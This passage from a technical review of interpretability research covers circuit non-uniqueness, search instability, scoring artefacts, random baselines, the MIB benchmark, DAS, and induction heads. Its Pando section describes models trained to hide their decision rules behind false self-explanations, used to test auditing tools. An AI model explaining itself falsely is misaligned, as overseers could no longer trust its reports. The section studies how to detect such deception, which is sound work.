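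Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or one can check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways:

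1. They started from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations.
2. They started from algorithms. They took the two constructions above and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values, testing each candidate with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements with perfect scores, including some for both algorithms.

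As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but multiple explanations remained.

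These counts slightly overstate how much the explanations differ, because Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily in a network this small. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, and preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

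Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second one for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for GPT-2's name task, then searched again with a penalty on every edge they had already used. Each circuit gave the right name on 100% of prompts when every other edge was set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. That is about twice the 46 shared edges expected from random selection. They then found 20 such circuits, and the number of edges common to all of them fell as they added more circuits. They also found a three-edge circuit, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of its edges.

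They conclude that GPT-2 supports the task through many distinct mechanisms in normal operation. Their results show that a circuit that works on its own need not be the only one, but the claim about normal operation is harder to establish. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are very important, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the search may have built a new way to do the task from GPT-2's parts instead of finding one that GPT-2 uses.

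*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), largely from the same group as the XOR study, separates two causes of non-uniqueness. The main problem for probes and sparse autoencoders is underspecification, where many models of the activations fit the same data. The main problem for ablation and circuit searches is overdetermination, where the network has several routes that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting what counts as an explanation, for example by limiting a probe's complexity, but they need more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

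### Repeating the same search

To judge how well two methods agree, it helps to know how consistent one method's results are when the data changes slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests this by rerunning a gradient-based circuit search, covering three tasks in GPT-2 and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For each, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the prompts and repeats others. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with fresh prompts from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

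Changing the settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, on a task that tests which years come after a given year, two versions of the search differed only in how they averaged scores and what they substituted for ablated activations. They returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which shared three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so the error rate gives no reason to prefer either.

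Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, the exact effect of patching an edge varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The gradient estimate of this effect is even more variable, with a standard deviation that often exceeds the mean. Some of the circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Circuits found from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, and on the name task the Llama circuits had error rates of 69% or more. Differences between circuits that don't work are not evidence that a model has many valid ones.

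*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoids this problem because most of its circuits work well, and it goes further in testing whether the differences matter. The task is to copy a token. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again, and the model should output the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so Bayat Makou and colleagues could vary word frequency without changing the task, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

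The circuits look specialised when compared by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, by 0.01 to 0.03. Circuits for rare words were also larger in four of the five models. But the overlap was modest even within a band, averaging 0.39 in the largest model.

Several tests indicate that these differences have little to do with how the models process rare and common words:

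- **Adding the band-specific edges.** In the largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. The supposedly specialised edges helped almost equally everywhere.
- **Keeping the common edges.** Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict. In the largest model, those edges alone recovered only 14%, probably because different searches pick different edges that can stand in for one another.
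- **Swapping activations.** Above 70 million parameters, copying the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another made the model output the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band did no better. The swaps worked best late in the network, where the stream may already hold the answer, so this is better evidence that the models store the answer in a common form than that they reach it by the same steps.
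- **Using another method.** A gradient-based search chose rather different edges, with an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60 with the original circuits. It also found no consistent advantage for a circuit on its own band, and at most 4.6 points.

The comparison with the gradient-based search is a small case of agreement between methods. The two methods select different edges for the circuit, but with both, frequency makes little difference to what the circuit does. They used the same prompts, however, and at equal size the gradient-based circuits recovered at most about 15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Frequency also made little difference in larger gradient-based circuits that recovered at least half of the accuracy.

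A pipeline that never detects specialisation would also have produced these results. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew a model used two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens, which told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt's other words and answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules, and in six of these, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recalling the table relied on feed-forward layers.

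The same pipeline separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and performed each other's tasks almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The control shows that the tests can detect a clear split between mechanisms in a tiny model, but it is less informative about a large model in which two mechanisms share most of their parts.

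The main study also covers only one family of models. A smaller repetition on subject–verb agreement gave similar results for transfer but not for circuit size. The search keeps or drops each edge at all token positions together, so two circuits that use the same edge at different positions would count as the same.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found circuits with almost nothing in common, but their search penalised overlap, while the Pythia searches could return to the same edges. They also studied different tasks and set unused edges to zero, whereas the main Pythia tests replaced them with values from other prompts. It may be that ordinary searches keep finding a common core and that a search designed to avoid it can still find another circuit that works. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports noise in the search and the existence of several equivalent small circuits,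 but does not settle whether the models contain independent routes. Testing that would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

### False agreement from scoring, ties and chance

The way researchers score circuits can make different circuits look alike. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. Source-level evaluation therefore treats two circuits as the same if they use the same components but different connections between them. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points.

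In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that even a minor detail like how ties are handled can create agreement. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They ranked each model's 1,024 attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and compared the top ten from each model. On prompts that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67, which suggests that the two models rely on many of the same heads.

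However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the list. If dozens of heads tie for the last few places in both models, this rule picks the same low-numbered heads for both. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores had not changed. A separate analysis that scored individual weights and had no ties at the cutoff gave an overlap of 0.006, about the same as chance.

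They also compared groups of connections between types of component. The overlap was 0.16, against 0.155 for a random baseline that took the scores into account. A high overlap can be close to chance too. Repeated searches in the same model gave overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size in the sparse model gave 0.75 to 0.77.

Other conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the share of the model's components in their circuits, and the order stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention differently. They recommend that circuit studies report the type of circuit, the extraction rule and its threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, the random baseline, and whether they compare heads or connections. Their experiments compare two models, but comparing ranked lists from two methods raises the same problem.

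### Random networks as a control

A random baseline for overlap shows how often two selections match by chance. Researchers separately run a method on a network with random weights to see whether it finds something to explain even when the network has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. A probe on the model's activations for 300 film reviews could predict to some extent whether a review was positive. One likely reason is that random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so the activations still carry traces of words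 such as "awful".

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, features from the trained and random models had similar automated interpretability scores, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well. Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has recovered something the model learned and uses, though they don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. They recommend random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

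*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which even causal methods, namely circuit searches and methods that align a network with a proposed algorithm, produced explanations for random networks. So a probe, an autoencoder and a causal method could all return plausible results for a network that has learned nothing. A useful control is to also measure how well two methods agree on a copy of the model with random weights. If they agree just as well there, their agreement does not depend on anything the model learned.

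Randomising the whole network tests only whether a result depends on training. Resetting a single block tests whether it depends on what that block learned, and comparison with a partly trained copy tests when it appeared during training. For probes, comparison with a random network removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. But the paper notes that passing this control is a low bar. Two methods can both distinguish a trained network from a random one and still give the wrong explanation of the trained one.

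### Testing whether two explanations are equivalent

A common reply is that many circuits can express one mechanism. Most people would say that two programs use the same algorithm if they sort a list in the same way but store their intermediate results in different places. The Pythia results support this reply for differences in edges. The reply also accounts for part of the XOR result, since many of the 159 placements are the same algorithm in different neurons. It does not account for the finding that two different algorithms fit one network equally well.

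Méloux and colleagues discuss the more pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, a disagreement between two explanations matters when they predict different outputs for some new input or intervention, which researchers can then test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network really runs needs stricter criteria. One option is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those a circuit leaves out.

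Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying that interpretation. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every such model, so they generate a sample by finding and altering components of a model that don't matter for the task. Each variant should work in the same way as the original.

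They then compare hidden representations, counting two as similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. In each of n rounds, a model scores a point if it is at least as similar to its own variant as to the other model. With s for the total points of both models,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other's only about half the time. Together they then score about one point per round, and congruity is close to 1. If they work differently, each is almost always closer to its own variant, so together they score about two points per round and congruity is close to 0.

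Sun and Toneva checked the measure on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also partly reflected how different two algorithms were.

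On the name task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The result is weaker evidence than the test with known algorithms, because models in one family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differed. Two of the smaller Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

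The method also needs a circuit to determine which components can safely change. If the circuit omits something important, the variants may no longer work the same way as the original. The test doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it still depends on a circuit search and inherits that search's instability.

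## Testing methods against known answers

Two methods can agree and both be wrong. Their agreement means more if each has found the right answer in cases where researchers already knew it. Researchers create such cases in three ways:

- **Planted algorithms.** They give a transformer a known algorithm, then check whether a method finds the components that run it. Tracr, a compiler, turns short programs directly into transformer weights. For InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, researchers used interchange interventions during training to make chosen components carry out the steps of a known algorithm.
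- **Specified variables.** They take an ordinary model, write down an algorithm it might use, and check whether a method can find one of the algorithm's intermediate values in the activations. The "known answer" here is really a hypothesis, since the model may use another algorithm.
- **Hidden rules.** They train a language model to make decisions by a secret rule, then check whether a method helps someone predict its decisions.

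### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Papers that introduce a method often test it on only one or two tasks and models. *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common set of tests. It covers four models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from a dataset called ARC. The benchmark includes only combinations of model and task in which the model gets at least 75% of answers right.

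The benchmark has a circuit track, where a method has to find the components behind a behaviour, and a variable track, where it has to find where a model stores a particular value. The variable track has an extra task about the country, continent and language of cities. Both tracks pair each prompt with a fixed second prompt, which supplies the replacement activations. The leaderboard uses private test prompts.

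### Ranking the circuit-finding methods

A method in the circuit track scores every connection (edge) in the model. The evaluator keeps the highest-scoring fraction k, gives all other edges their values from the second prompt, and measures the faithfulness f(k) of what remains. Two numbers summarise the results over all circuit sizes:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. The evaluator measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. A random ranking typically has a faithfulness near 0 with 50% of the edges and 1 with all of them, so it gets a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

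Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known circuit for the name task. For this model they report the AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it, which would be 0.5 for random scoring.

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Name task, GPT-2 (CMD, lower is better) | Five Llama tasks (mean CMD, lower is better) |
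|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, averaged over interpolated activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Gradient estimate with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over interpolated inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Gradient estimate for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
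| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | too slow to run |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rank the version averaged over inputs first on both CPR and CMD across all models and tasks, with several others close behind. Methods that score edges do much better than those that score whole components, partly because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

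The methods rank quite differently on the planted circuit than on ordinary models. Information flow routes, which look for similarity between one component's output and the next one's input, do as well as the best method overall on the planted circuit but poorly on ordinary models. Real patching has the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit. The comparison includes only one planted model, and CMD measures behaviour while AUROC measures whether the edges are right. Even so, a good CMD is weak evidence that a method has found the right edges.

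Mueller and colleagues suggest that real patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately. Too few examples would normally push the AUROC towards 0.5, but it was 0.28. Testing components separately can mislead. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2's name circuit, where backup heads take over if the main heads stop working. Patching each group by itself gave an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they also held later components at their original values to prevent compensation, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

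### RelP and the later leaderboard

Gradient estimates are cheap but can be very inaccurate. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, costs the same and changes only how the gradient is computed. It treats attention weights, rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron as constants, much as attribution graphs freeze attention. Many newer models also multiply two signals together in their feed-forward layers. With the nonlinear part constant, such a layer computes g(x) = s(ax)(bx), so

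x · dg/dx = 2g(x)

and the gradient would count its contribution twice. RelP halves the gradient there.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient estimate and RelP with real patching on 100 name-task prompts. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for the ordinary estimate and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark's Llama tasks and got a mean CMD of 0.08, level with the ordinary gradient estimate. RelP therefore has little advantage over ordinary gradients when the test is whether circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks behave like the full model.

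Later entrants improved on the original circuit results, but the best method depends on the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which combining several methods gave the best CPR. Removing edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples helped one team get some of the best CMD scores, but its entry did badly on Llama's multiple-choice task (0.45, against 0.09 for the plain gradient estimate).

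*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) produced the largest jump. Its method learns the edge scores by picking a random circuit size at each training step, keeping the highest-scoring edges, mostly replacing the rest, and adjusting the scores to preserve the model's answer. Its average CPR on the leaderboard is 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Taken literally, this means that the circuits' preference for the right answer was on average 5.6 times as strong as the full model's. Such circuits leave out parts that normally work against the right answer, so they describe the model's behaviour poorly. The paper notes that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it.

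Vaidyanathan and colleagues confirmed the problem by splitting the CPR into the areas below and above a faithfulness of 1. Most of the Matryoshka method's lead came from the area above 1. Their own competing method had a better CMD but a worse CPR. They had an interest in promoting it, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

CMD is the more relevant score when the goal is to explain a model rather than to find the parts that help it most. But *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD worsens when a method correctly gives high importance to components that push against the answer, because including them in the circuit lowers faithfulness.

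### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) was the strongest of the original methods in the variable track. It looks for the directions in an activation that hold one variable of a written algorithm and tests them with interchange interventions.

Take the question "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with the choices A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown. A possible algorithm is to find the position of the right choice (fourth), then output the letter at that position (D). Suppose a second prompt labels its choices P, Q, R and S, and the right choice is the second one, Q. To find where the model stores the position, a researcher proceeds as follows:

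1. Choose a layer and a token, such as the last token of the prompt.
2. Choose a number of directions and start with random ones at right angles to each other. Together they define the projection P in the swap formula given earlier.
3. Work out the expected answer. Running the algorithm on the first prompt with the position from the second gives "B".
4. Make the swap in the model. Run both prompts, replace the part of the first activation that lies along the chosen directions with the corresponding part of the second, and let the model finish.
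5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that "B" becomes more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs of prompts, then count how often the swap gives the expected answer on new pairs. This percentage is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the directions held the answer letter instead of its position, the swap would produce "Q". The test can therefore distinguish the letter from its position, which a probe might easily fail to do.

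The researcher still has to choose how many directions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS that learns the number during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets out a more general form, in which a learned reversible transformation splits the activation into one subspace per variable and a remainder for everything irrelevant to the behaviour.

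### DAS against masking, PCA and SAE features

The other methods in the track start from a fixed set of units and learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. The units can be single coordinates of the residual stream (which the benchmark calls neurons), principal components (PCA, the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. These are the accuracies for finding the position of the right choice in Llama-3.1-8B, on the easier ARC questions:

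| What the method swaps | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 74% | 84% |
| Selected principal components | 72% | 83% |
| Selected single coordinates | 69% | 82% |
| Selected SAE features | 55% | 67% |
| The whole activation | 47% | 72% |

On the colour questions, with about 100 training examples, DAS reached 91% in its best layer, against 74% for principal components, 73% for single coordinates and 65% for SAE features. DAS has an advantage by design, because it is the only one of these methods that uses the written algorithm to construct its directions. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a standard for comparing methods that don't use the algorithm.

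The weak results for SAE features are more informative, because the masks over coordinates and principal components were chosen with the same help. The test used public SAEs. Someone had already named the variable, so the test does not measure how useful SAEs are for discovering variables that nobody has thought of.

A low score can also mean the algorithm is wrong. For two-digit addition, the specified variable was the carried 1. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In its best layer, DAS produced such changes 35% of the time in Gemma-2 and 65% of the time in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 score as chance. They say these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions captures.

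High scores also need careful interpretation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but closer study showed that this representation could be broken down into the identities of the words. Méloux and colleagues found with XOR that two different algorithms can both pass the interchange test perfectly.

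More flexible searches increase this risk. One team in the 2025 competition added nonlinear functions to DAS. Best-layer accuracy rose from 64% to 79% for the country of a city in Llama-3.1, but stayed at 65% for the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method could find any variable, including one that the model does not have, and that further checks are needed.

### Pando: finding a rule the model hides

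An interpretability tool may appear to reveal what a model is doing when asking the model would have worked as well. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate what the tool contributes from what the model would say if asked. The benchmark is a simplified version of auditing a model for hidden aims.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car, based on ten named fields. Each copy followed its own randomly generated decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to explain their real decision tree, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third had no training in explanation.

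For each copy, one language model (GPT-5.1) saw ten cases with the copy's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second model (GPT-4.1) applied that rule to 90 new cases. Only the tool output differed between conditions. The figures show how often the predictions were right:

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
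|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise RelP helped most, adding about 4 to 5 percentage points over the ten answers alone, while ordinary gradients added about 3. No other tool helped reliably. With three answers instead of ten, RelP's advantage grew to about 10 points.

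The gains are real but modest, and most of the 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way. A simple program, built with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees, took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten answers. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the model, and nearly matched RelP on the copies that gave false explanations.

RelP was better at identifying which fields mattered than at predicting decisions. For copies without explanation training, it raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly included fields, from 61.6% to 78.4%. Predicting decisions also requires the exact thresholds, such as a risk score above 70, which ten examples are often not enough to determine.

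Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the tools differed. In the car-buying copies, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for ordinary gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores came from which field was being scored, so those scores mostly reflected the content of the question, while RelP's reflected how the model used it.

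They then had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these tools. After 78 experiments, its best version beat RelP by only one or two points.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding includes the ability to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs. Pando tests this ability for simple rules that researchers chose. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a competition planned to open in July 2026, applies the same idea to strong mathematical models whose mechanisms nobody knows.

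In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), contestants have to say whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will still be right on most variants of it. The organisers make the variants by changing details of the problem, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and calculate the new answers using a worked solution in code. They planned to use 180 problems, half of them never published, and at least eight models.

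This test doesn't require researchers to agree on the mechanism, because the model's later answers show who was right. The organisers cite similar earlier attempts by Huang and colleagues (2025), who looked for signs of generalisation in internal circuits, and Li and colleagues (2025), who looked for them in attention patterns.

Early baselines suggest that the task is hard. On a sample of problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last input token reached 58% (±7.5 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69% (±10 points), compared with 50% for chance. Confidence can help predict a failure without explaining it, so even a winning entry might not describe how the model solves the problem.

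### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

Critics of tests with planted answers often object that researchers plant mechanisms they can describe, which may be tidier than those a model learns by itself. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in InterpBench are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Štefánik and colleagues argue that such controlled settings limit what existing benchmarks can teach us about frontier models.

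Zhong and colleagues accept that Pando gives up some realism, but argue that its negative results still count because a tool that struggles in an easy setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. This is reasonable if planted rules are easier for the tool to detect. That is doubtful for the SAEs and transcoders in Pando, because Google and others trained them on the original Gemma-2, before Zhong and colleagues added the rules. They may have lacked features for the new rules, and versions trained on the altered copies might have done better.

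The reply also does nothing to support positive results. A method that finds a planted mechanism may still miss a natural one, so success with planted mechanisms needs support from ordinary models. RelP has some such support. It closely tracked real patching in several unaltered models, and it was the most useful tool for recovering Pando's rules. Both results concern which inputs or components matter, so they support RelP's claims about location but provide little evidence about whether it can identify an algorithm.

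## Copying, name-tracking and grammar in small and mid-sized models

Researchers have studied four behaviours in ordinary language models closely enough to compare methods: copying a repeated phrase, working out which of two people receives an object, completing a range of years, and making a verb agree with its subject. They have proposed step-by-step algorithms for the first three, but for verb agreement they know mostly which units matter.

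### Induction heads

After a text that mentions "Professor Green", a language model that reaches the word "Professor" again will usually predict "Green". Two attention heads in different layers can do this:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. The residual stream at "Green" then records that the token before it was "Professor".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Professor" searches for a position whose preceding token was "Professor". Its query matches the key at "Green", so it attends there.
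3. The induction head copies "Green" to the current position and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues discovered this mechanism in their two-layer models and traced it in the weights. One-layer models can't implement it, because the second head uses the output of the first and so has to be in a later layer.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for such heads in 34 transformers. Weights are much harder to analyse in large models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came next last time, and must raise that token's logit. Random tokens ensure that the model can't rely on memorised phrases. For a sequence of s tokens that appears twice, a common score for the attention part is

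induction score = average over i of w(s+i, i+1)

where w(s+i, i+1) is the attention weight from the i-th token of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. With a cutoff of 0.3 on such a score, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Similar models with a separate copying module had only 4, yet copied better.

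Later work supports the matching rule and adds variants. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words or phrases and matter for tasks such as translating a word. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports using SAEs to distinguish heads that match a long preceding string from heads that match a short one.

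Ordinary attribution graphs freeze attention, so they can't show how an induction head matches the current token to earlier text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that explains attention through pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In 2026, Anthropic researchers broke down the attention of a "fuzzy" induction head this way in the Transformer Circuits Thread. For a head that copies exactly, the strongest pair should be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The fuzzy head instead matched the sound "-ea" at the ends of lines, as in "dream" and "gleam".

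#### Their role in in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token and at the 50th. During training, this measure improved abruptly just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

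"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose output represents the task. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

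The top induction heads and top function-vector (FV) heads were mostly different, with no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the rest. But heads' induction and FV scores were correlated, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removed some heads that carried task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while leaving the top 2% of the other type intact. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it considerably.

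On the loss-based measure, the order reversed and induction heads mattered more, at least in models above 345 million parameters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to measure. Model size also matters, since the two types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model.

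Induction heads could still be important during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many FV heads started out as induction heads, and speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the FV mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by training a 1-billion-parameter model with the loss excluded on tokens it could have predicted by copying, which were 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. In a shorter run, excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

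On 34 tasks whose answers the model can't get by copying, such as naming a country's capital, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some tasks, the examples often included the right answer. When they never did, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. This is evidence against the idea that few-shot learning requires strong induction heads to form abruptly. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can arise without any induction heads, because the scores are low and the altered model still developed some weak ones.

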